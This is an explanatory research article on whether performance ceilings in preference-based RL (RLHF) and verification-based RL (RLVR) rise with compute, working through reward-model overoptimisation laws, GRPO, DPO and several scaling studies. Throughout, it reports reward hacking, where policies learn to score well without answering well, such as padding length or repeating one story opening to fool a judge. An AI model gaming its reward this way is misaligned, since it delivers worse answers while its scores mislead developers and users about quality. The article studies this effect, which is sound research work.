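# Does the performance ceiling of training on checkable rewards rise with compute, and does training on preferences differ?

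## The two training methods and what a ceiling means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pretraining, it learns to continue text. Reinforcement learning (RL) later adjusts the model so that its answers earn a higher score, called the reward. In preference-based training, or RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the reward comes from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. In verification-based training, or RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), the reward comes from a program that checks the answer by comparing a number with the known solution, running unit tests on code, or passing a proof to a proof checker. Researchers have seen models stop improving, or get worse, as they put more computation into preference-based training. Many forecasts of AI progress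 assume that verification-based training avoids this problem. Whether it does depends partly on the evidence and partly on how one defines a ceiling.

### From pretraining to a policy

In pretraining, the network processes a large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting network, called the base model, can generate text by repeatedly sampling a token and appending it. Developers usually then use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers by the same token-by-token method. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models can still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe after both steps, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than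 to write an ideal one.

Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't use example answers. In RL, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt some probability. The policy writes a response, a reward model or a checker scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. RL compute is the total computation used in this loop. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from Xiaomi, puts the cost of RL for the larger model at $2.6 million, of which 43.8% went on generating answers, 43.5% on updating the policy and 12.7% on grading.

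### Preference-based training

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out the method that most later work follows. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations, then had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model learns from those pairs.

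The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two such numbers into a prediction about a person's choice between a winning response $y_w$ and a losing one $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

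Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a lead of two gives it 88%. The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the reward model puts the preferred response one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts that response one point behind, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average of these losses.

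The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, as Liu and colleagues note. A reward-model score therefore has no natural zero and no maximum. The labels are also noisy. In Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT project, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models matched the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time (69.6% for labellers left out of training). That accuracy was enough to be very useful, since people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

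The last step trains the policy to maximise

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts and over the policy's own responses. Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved. Suppose the starting model picks between two answers half and half, and the trained one picks the first 90% of the time. The KL divergence is then $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. Had nothing changed, it would be zero.

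The KL penalty is needed because the reward model isn't reliable everywhere. Most of the comparisons in the InstructGPT project came from the fine-tuned starting policies, so the further the policy moves from them, the less relevant training data the reward model has. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose for a while and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. This is called overoptimisation, where the reward in training rises while true quality stalls or falls. The KL penalty didn't help much in their runs. It had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this result may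 depend on their settings.

They also caution against treating KL divergence as a universal measure of how much optimisation has taken place. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and different optimisation methods use very different amounts of KL for the same improvement. KL comparisons are therefore safe within one method but doubtful across methods.

### Verification-based training

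*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name RLVR. The method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, applied the idea at large scale. For maths, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Answers that kept their reasoning inside designated tags received a second reward of equal weight.

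DeepSeek trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it introduced in an earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Any such method needs a baseline, because a correct answer to an easy question should be reinforced less than a correct answer to a hard one. The older standard algorithm, PPO, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network about the size of the policy that predicts how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces the value model with the average reward of a group of answers sampled for the same question.

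Take a group of eight answers, of which the checker accepts two. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The two correct answers get (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 each, and the six wrong ones get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58 each. The update then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to those numbers, with a cap on how much any one update can change. Other groups of eight come out like this:

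| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The rarer a success is within its group, the more strongly the method reinforces it. The top and bottom rows matter most for ceilings. When all the answers fail, the average is zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an exploration problem. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries, a group of eight answers has about a 4% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, has about a 27% chance. So in its plain form the method needs a base model that can already do the task occasionally.

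The model in *DeepSeek-R1* that was trained only on checkable rewards went from solving 15.6% of problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, to 77.9% after 10,400 training steps with 16 sampled answers per question. Both scores count one attempt per problem.

GRPO does not require checkable rewards, though the two often appear together. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO with a trained reward model. The final RL stage of *DeepSeek-R1* mixed checkable rewards with preference rewards, which were based on another language model's judgements instead of people's. DeepSeek used the preference reward for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, where the policy learns to score well without answering well. This was a practical decision about one model and one reward model, not a measurement of a ceiling.

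Verification-based training has also come to rely less on the KL penalty. DeepSeek cut the penalty's weight from 0.04 in the earlier paper to 0.001, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out, in line with other large-scale training reports. The penalty limits how far a policy moves from its starting point, but that distance doesn't affect whether a sum is correct.

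### Pass rates and plateaus

Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate both: draw $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one. Then average over problems. For the group of eight with two correct answers, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

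The gap between the two can be large. Codex, the model in that paper, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with a single sample and 70.2% with 100. Achieving the higher rate in practice requires a way to pick out a correct answer from the 100 samples, which is easy with unit tests but otherwise hard.

Pass@k at large k measures coverage, the range of problems a model can solve at all. Training can raise pass@1 without changing coverage. One of the Codex problems had a success rate of 0.17 per attempt. If training raised that to 0.9, pass@1 would increase fivefold, but pass@100 would barely change, because a hundred attempts at 0.17 almost always include a success. The two measures can therefore have different ceilings.

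A plateau is a stretch of training in which more compute brings almost no gain. It may be the ceiling or a fixable fault. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about RL runs on small clusters, lists a flat solve rate with a nonzero reward as a symptom, and advises first checking whether the model can do the task and whether rewards are too rare. It also mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The book covers rewards checked by programs, so overoptimisation is evidently not confined to reward models trained on preferences.

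### Three questions behind one phrase

The ceiling of a training setup is the score it approaches as RL compute grows without limit, with model, data and method held fixed. By this definition, the ceiling cannot rise with RL compute, which can only bring the model closer to it. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, more compute means more passes over the same training problems, and the ceiling is one parameter of the S-shaped curve they fit to the results.

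It is hard to tell from the middle of a training run how far off the ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that a curve with a ceiling typically flattens only late, well beyond the compute available to most training runs. Before that point, a log-linear rule fits about as well, and it has no ceiling because every doubling of compute adds the same number of points.

People who say that "the ceiling scales" often mean that compute spent elsewhere changes it. A larger model, more pretraining, longer answers or a better reward model each make a new setup with its own ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted ceilings for ten runs of a 20-million-parameter model and got values from 0.12 to 0.47, higher where pretraining had gone better. It used a model this small because only runs at that size levelled off within the compute budget.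 In preference training, Gao and colleagues got higher gold scores from larger reward models and from more comparison data.

Some of what moves a ceiling has little to do with compute. Khatri and colleagues raised their fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, so the lower figure was partly a result of rounding error and not the limit of verification-based training. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) concludes that a better benchmark score may reflect a higher ceiling, a faster approach to the same one, or a change in what the benchmark measures.

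A developer can run out of money long before performance reaches a ceiling. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds ten points. Performance is still rising steadily, but the second ten points take ten times as much additional compute as the first. Khatri and colleagues put the RL run behind DeepSeek's verification-only model at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. One tenfold increase would take that to 37.5%, and another to nearly four times the pretraining compute.

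### Why a flat curve proves little

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so every accuracy curve that keeps rising must eventually flatten, whatever produced it. If every tenfold increase in compute doubles the odds of a right answer, accuracy that starts at 50% rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and then 97%. The gain per step shrinks from 17 points to 3, even though the odds keep doubling. A log-linear rule that adds ten points per tenfold increase would take accuracy from 50% to 100% in five steps, then predict impossible values above 100%.

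Khatri and colleagues chose their curve partly because accuracy has this bound, so fitting it to any data will give a ceiling. The level of the ceiling is more informative than its existence. The 100% limit on accuracy would be enough to explain a ceiling of 98%, but it doesn't explain the 61% ceiling fitted for the best recipe in their comparison on held-out maths problems.

Reward-model scores have the opposite defect, because they have no upper bound and can keep rising indefinitely. Under overoptimisation, they rise while the answers get worse. We therefore learn very little by comparing a reward-model curve with an accuracy curve. A fair test of the two methods needs a common measure of quality that neither method trains on.

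Researchers give different accounts of what sets the ceiling. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the optimistic case that a deterministic check closes the gap between the reward and the real goal, though its feedback is sparse and all-or-nothing. Khatri and colleagues hold that verification-based training also has ceilings, which vary by recipe. Verma argues that RL sharpens what the base model can already do without expanding it, which would put the limit in pretraining. *CUA-Gym* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, emphasizes the supply of tasks, since a run on 12,000 checked tasks reached higher performance than runs on 3,000 or 1,400. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) similarly treats the amount of preference data as a budget separate from how far the policy moves. In *Reasoning over mathematical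 objects* (2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues doubt that developers must choose between the two rewards. They train a language model to reason before it judges, and report that it beats both conventional reward models and rule-based checkers. Several of these views are compatible. A fixed recipe can have a hard ceiling, as Khatri's group maintains, and adding tasks can still raise it because doing so changes the recipe.

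## The case that preference-based training levels off whatever the compute

A reward model estimates what people prefer from a limited number of comparisons. Its score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus some error. Training pushes the policy towards answers with high scores, which can come from real quality or from error in the answer's favour. The more strongly training optimises for the score, the more often the policy produces answers that score highly because of error.

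More RL compute doesn't fix this, because all the information about what people want comes from the comparisons. If a developer generates ten times as many answers and scores them with the same reward model, the scores still come from the same estimate, with the same errors. If no other factor matters, quality stops improving at some level of compute and gets worse beyond it.

In one example, Gao and colleagues had a 1.2-billion-parameter model answer the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and kept the answer that a 12-million-parameter reward model scored highest. Out of 10 attempts, that was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a rambling answer about a tornado, which the small reward model scored 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge. The "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. Out of 30,000 attempts, the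 winner was a sentence about potholes. The gold model rated it slightly above the sponge, at 0.55, which shows that the gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. Results for single questions are this noisy, and a regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

Not every error makes quality fall. Suppose the error is pure noise, unrelated to anything in the answer. A higher score then still means a better answer on average, just by less than the score suggests. Under simple assumptions about the distributions, Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score brings

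$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true quality, where $X$ is quality and $Z$ is noise. If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, that comes to 0.75 points. Quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy changes. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well past the length where extra words help, and the reward model's training data has no comparisons that would correct it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline they measured to failures like this, outside the range of the training data.

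### Two fitted laws

Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The smaller reward models, or proxies, had from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on 90% of those labels. Besides reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n, which needs no training. The policy writes $n$ answers, and the one the proxy scores highest becomes the output.

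They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and found that two formulas fitted:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

$R$ is the gold score, set to zero for the starting policy. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality rises early on, and $b$ sets how fast the errors reduce it.

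The best-of-n law is better supported than the RL law. Gao and colleagues chose it from runs with up to 1,000 answers per question, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000 before measuring them. They chose the RL law after several alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse, and it can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

### Where the peak falls

Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, values invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Under reinforcement learning the true reward is $d(1 - 0.25\log d)$, using the natural logarithm. Its slope is $0.75 - 0.25\log d$, which reaches zero when $\log d = 3$. The peak is therefore at $d = e^3$, about 20, and the true reward there is 20 × (1 − 0.75), or about 5. After that it falls:

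| Distance $d$ | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.1 | −1.4 |

In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps, and so to compute. If the policy in the example takes 1,000 steps to reach the peak, it has 85% of the peak reward after 500 steps, 61% after 2,000, and none after about 2,700. These proportions don't depend on the invented values, because at $t$ times the peak distance the RL law gives a fraction $t(1 - \log t)$ of the peak reward, whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

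On such a curve, the true reward keeps falling after its peak, so there is no ceiling for the policy to approach. The best a developer can do is stop at the peak. The proxy score is still rising at that point, so knowing when to stop requires an independent measure of quality.

With the same constants, best-of-n would peak at $d = 2$, which means choosing from about 150 answers, but each method has its own constants, so the comparison isn't fair. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and RL reached the higher peak.

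### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models helped mainly by lowering $b$. For RL, Gao and colleagues could hold $a$ fixed across reward model sizes and let only $b$ fall, approximately with the logarithm of the parameter count. In the example, a small cut in $b$, from 0.25 to 0.20, moves the peak from $d = 20$ to $d = 55$ and more than doubles the reward there, from 5 to 11. A better reward model can therefore raise the peak, but more policy training against the same reward model can't.

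The results for different amounts of data support the point about information. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave no improvement over one, but a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which took the same amount of computation, gave substantially better results.

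The researchers trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started higher and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This surprised the researchers, because a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's weaknesses sooner. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results, but two policy sizes are very few for a trend.

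The gold model is a bigger worry. The proxies were trained on its labels without any noise and shared its architecture, so their errors may resemble its errors more than they resemble people's. The setup also leaves out human labellers' tendency to sometimes choose an answer that merely looks right, a fault that even a perfect model of their choices would inherit. Gao and colleagues list both problems as limitations, and the second suggests that real preference training could go wrong in ways their curves don't capture.

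### Training directly on comparisons

If the trouble comes from a separate reward model, an obvious remedy is to do without one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparison pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Mathematically, the policy's own probabilities take the place of the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that is the same for every answer to } x$$

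Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall anyway. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, with seven settings of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose constraint on KL, the best results came after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

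Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the fit is good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but weak evidence for the formula's logarithmic term. Larger models overoptimised less here, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model hardly overoptimised at all under one of the three methods. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size, because in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so making it larger enlarges both.

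Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, found the same pattern in a later direct method. They varied the margin by which training pushes the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one. On models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, wider margins first raised the win rate and then lowered it.

### Larger policies and 200,000 prompts

Most of these experiments used small models and a simulated or automated judge. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) used models closer in size to commercial ones. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models, with policies from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. They measured quality mostly on benchmarks with known answers, including MATH (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

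They began by varying how many answers the policy generates for each prompt: 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 4. The 9B policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks before reinforcement learning, and these were its averages afterwards, under the two RL algorithms PPO and GRPO:

| Reward model and algorithm | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9B, PPO | 52.3 | 53.0 |
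| 9B, GRPO | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B, PPO | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 32B, GRPO | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Sampling four times as many answers per prompt raised scores by between 0.1 and 1.1 points. With PPO, using the larger reward model with 4 answers per prompt improved scores more than using the smaller one with 16. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the policy did significantly worse with 16 answers per prompt than with fewer.

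More prompts didn't help much either. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 of them. The reward rose steadily during training, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then went almost flat. This is milder than Gao and colleagues' result, where scores collapsed, but in both cases the reward kept rising after performance had stopped improving much.

Their most discouraging result is that larger policies gained less from RL. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA shrank from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B policy. The gain also shrank with policy size when they used a 200B reward model, so the reward model being smaller than the policy can't be the whole explanation.

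Some of this fall may occur just because scores can't exceed 100% and a larger model usually starts higher, so it has less room to improve. For example, multiplying the odds of a right answer by 1.2 adds 4.5 points to a model at 50% but only 2.8 to a model at 80%. The fall from 4.4 to 1.9 is steeper than that, and how much of it the limit explains depends on where each policy started on each benchmark.

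### What the plateau on maths and code proves

Hou and colleagues' study, which people cite as evidence that preference training doesn't scale, used a reward model trained only partly on preferences. About 40% of the training data was general chat, made up of pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. The rest was maths and code, made up of individual answers labelled right or wrong. So on the benchmarks where performance levelled off, the reward was largely a learned estimate of correctness rather than of human preference.

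The results therefore count against learned rewards in general. The argument at the start of this section applies to any reward that is sometimes wrong in ways a policy can find, including a checker that makes mistakes. The drop on AlignBench is closer to a test of preference-based training itself, but it comes from one benchmark, and general chat was the area where the larger reward model didn't help. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have been fitting noise in the preference labels.

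They also have no run that replaces the reward model with an actual check of the final answer while keeping the policy and prompts the same. Without one, nobody can say how much of the plateau comes from the learned reward, because training with a true checker might have levelled off on those prompts too.

One measurement by Hou and colleagues suggests that the reward wasn't the only limit. Performance rose considerably more when they used the reward model to pick the best of $n$ answers than when they trained the policy on the same reward model with $n$ answers per prompt. So the reward model's scores still held useful information about answer quality that training had not exploited. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the argument, in which training has already extracted everything useful from the estimate and only the errors remain. Hou and colleagues name both inaccurate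 reward models and current training methods as possible causes.

### Replications in 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a large-scale replication comes from ByteDance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models of roughly 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. Adding five million prompts to the initial one million brought no improvement. Test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then gradually declined.

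The researchers looked at the new prompts to find out why. Their main reward model compared each response with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 was supposed to mean that the response was better. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that a substantial portion were worse than the references and that the highest scores coincided with the worst cases of reward hacking. They got better results by keeping only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores. Raising that share to 20% or 50% made performance worse again.

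What makes this study especially useful is that it used rewards of different reliability in one training setup:

| How the reward judged the answer | When test scores stopped improving |
|---|---|
| A program checked it directly, for instance by running code | They kept improving throughout |
| A model compared it with a known correct answer | Around step 2,800 |
| A preference-trained model scored it, or a model compared it with the best of several sampled answers | Around step 2,100, then a decline |

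The argument predicts this order, since it holds that gains run out sooner the more the reward depends on a learned estimate. But the different rewards were also used on different tasks. Programs checked code, while model comparisons without a known answer covered tasks like creative writing, which may be harder to keep improving at whatever the reward. Shen and colleagues are also inconsistent about maths, listing it in one passage among the abilities that rose and then fell, and in another among those that improved steadily.

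They also point to the policy's answers becoming less varied as training went on, a cause unrelated to errors in the reward. When the answers are nearly the same, reinforcement learning has little to choose between. If this held the scores back, a perfect reward model would have helped less than the argument implies.

DeepSeek had similar trouble with its helpfulness reward model. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* briefly describes an example of reward hacking that worsened performance on complex reasoning tasks. The problem has therefore occurred in the development of a widely used model as well as in experiments designed to provoke it.

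Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the gold-model experiment and then tried the standard remedy of collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model. They used small models, with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. But the gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every variant.

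Gao and colleagues had calculated that, if the $k$ rounds of this procedure each cover an equal share of the distance, their law implies that the final reward rises by $b\,d\log k$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, as in the example, four rounds would raise the peak from 5 to 20, and the peak would keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. They warned that this growth had to break down eventually, and Wolf and colleagues saw returns diminish almost at once. That result isn't a clean test of the formula, because the most successful variant restarted the policy from its original state each round, so the distances never added up as the formula assumes. The variant that continued from the latest policy did worst, since it couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation.

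The newest replication, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), uses creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Language-model judges each read two stories by the policy and wrote a verdict, some straight away and others after reasoning. The policy then trained on the winner by DPO. A separate 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the policies on an Elo scale like the one used in chess.

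In one run, a 4B policy rose to 803 points and then fell to 501 by step 460. Its judge had been specially trained and reasoned before answering. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the policy at its peak to the later version about 85% of the time. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size was at 542 at that step, so by then the specially trained judge had produced the worse policy. Across eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training with reasoning judges, and 60 with judges that answered directly.

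The reasoning judges were nonetheless more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. This fits the idea that the damaging errors lie outside the data developers use to test a reward model, although Raychev and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism. It also means that developers can't tell from a test score how much training a reward model will withstand.

Their results give much weaker support for a limit that holds "whatever the compute". Several of the best runs scored highest at or near the last step measured, so any peak would have come after the experiment ended. Larger judges also tended to produce higher peaks.

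The studies also disagree about larger policies. In the creative-writing experiments with reasoning judges, the 8B policy peaked near step 130, the 4B policy near step 320 and the smaller ones towards the end of training, although the 8B policy reached the highest peak. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made almost no difference to the KL divergence at the peak. Measuring in steps rather than KL doesn't explain the disagreement, because the KL divergence of Gao and colleagues' larger policy grew less per step, which should have delayed its peak. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. That fairly describes the rise and fall, but not how policy size affects it.

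The ratings themselves may also be unreliable. When both policy and judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version trained with a direct-answer judge began with the same line, yet the gold judge rated them highly. Raychev and colleagues had another model from the same family compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred those from the direct-answer runs in 42, close to half. If a policy learns to exploit a weakness that the gold judge shares with the training judge, measured quality will keep rising after a human reader would have noticed a decline, so the true peak could come earlier than the curves show.

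## The case that the limit of preference-based training can be raised

Most of the plateaus in those studies appeared when researchers held a reward model fixed and kept optimising against it. On the opposing view, the reward model causes such a plateau, so a developer who hits one should spend compute and data on improving the reward instead of on more RL. Gao and colleagues' own results lend this view some support, since larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher peaks. But they found no simple formula for the effect of data, so it wasn't clear how high the peak could go with more of it.

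Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias offer a formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and $K$ the KL divergence the policy is allowed. The gain in true reward over the starting policy then grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

More optimisation helps until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. After that, only more comparisons help.

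### Picking the best of many draws

The formula comes from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that picks without information about quality gets the average. A policy that picks the best of $N$ answers gains at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ over that on average, and comes close to this bound when $N$ is very large. The bound grows slowly with $N$. With $\sigma = 1$, it is 3.0 for 100 answers and 4.3 for 10,000.

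Picking the best of $N$ answers moves the policy by a KL divergence of roughly $\log N$, so a KL budget of $K$ limits $N$ and caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This cap agrees with the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

The data limits $N$ too. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the policy has no information about any others. Only some of those answers will suit a given prompt. If that share is $p$, the policy has about $2pM$ known answers to choose from. Putting the two limits together gives

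$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

This holds however the developer uses the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can get within a constant factor of the bound. Their method picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compares every pair once, so 5,000 comparisons are enough to rank 100 answers. Although 5,000 comparisons could have involved 10,000 answers, the logarithm of 100 is half that of 10,000, and for large budgets the guaranteed gain falls short of the bound by a factor of only about $\sqrt{2}$. With noisy labels, the method ranks answers by the share of their comparisons they won, and the noise averages out.

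To see what happens when data and optimisation grow together, take $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 1\%$, a value invented for the example:

| Comparisons | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible gain | 3.26 | 3.90 | 4.45 | 4.94 |
| KL needed to reach it | 5.3 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 12.2 |

Each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies 2.3 more KL, which under best-of-n means choosing from about ten times as many answers. If comparisons and KL both keep growing, the gain has no ceiling. But larger gains require far more comparisons. Doubling the first gain in the table, from 3.26 to 6.52, would take about 80 billion.

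The theory leaves out overoptimisation. Its reward model is the best estimate possible from the comparisons, and a policy trained on such an estimate eventually stops improving but never gets worse. So the formula describes the height of the peak in Gao and colleagues' curves, but not the fall that follows.

The theory may be too pessimistic in another respect. It treats the draws as independent, so comparing two answers gives the reward model no information about a third. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to answers nobody has compared, and $p$ captures this only crudely.

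### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300,000 pairs of these answers. The team trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of the labelled pairs. On 128 new prompts, they used each proxy to pick from up to 8,192 answers and measured the highest gold reward its picks reached.

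With noiseless labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in those peaks. For the 0.6B proxies, it compares with the alternatives like this:

| Peak reward grows with | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |

This is good evidence that returns to data are roughly logarithmic, but weak evidence for the square root. At 0.6B the two best formulas are statistically indistinguishable. The square root fits the larger proxies better when labels are noiseless. When the researchers added realistic noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels, the fit fell to about 95% or 96%, and at 0.6B the plain logarithm did slightly better. The choice matters for forecasts because under a plain logarithm every tenfold increase in data adds the same amount, while under the square root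 each increase adds less than the one before.

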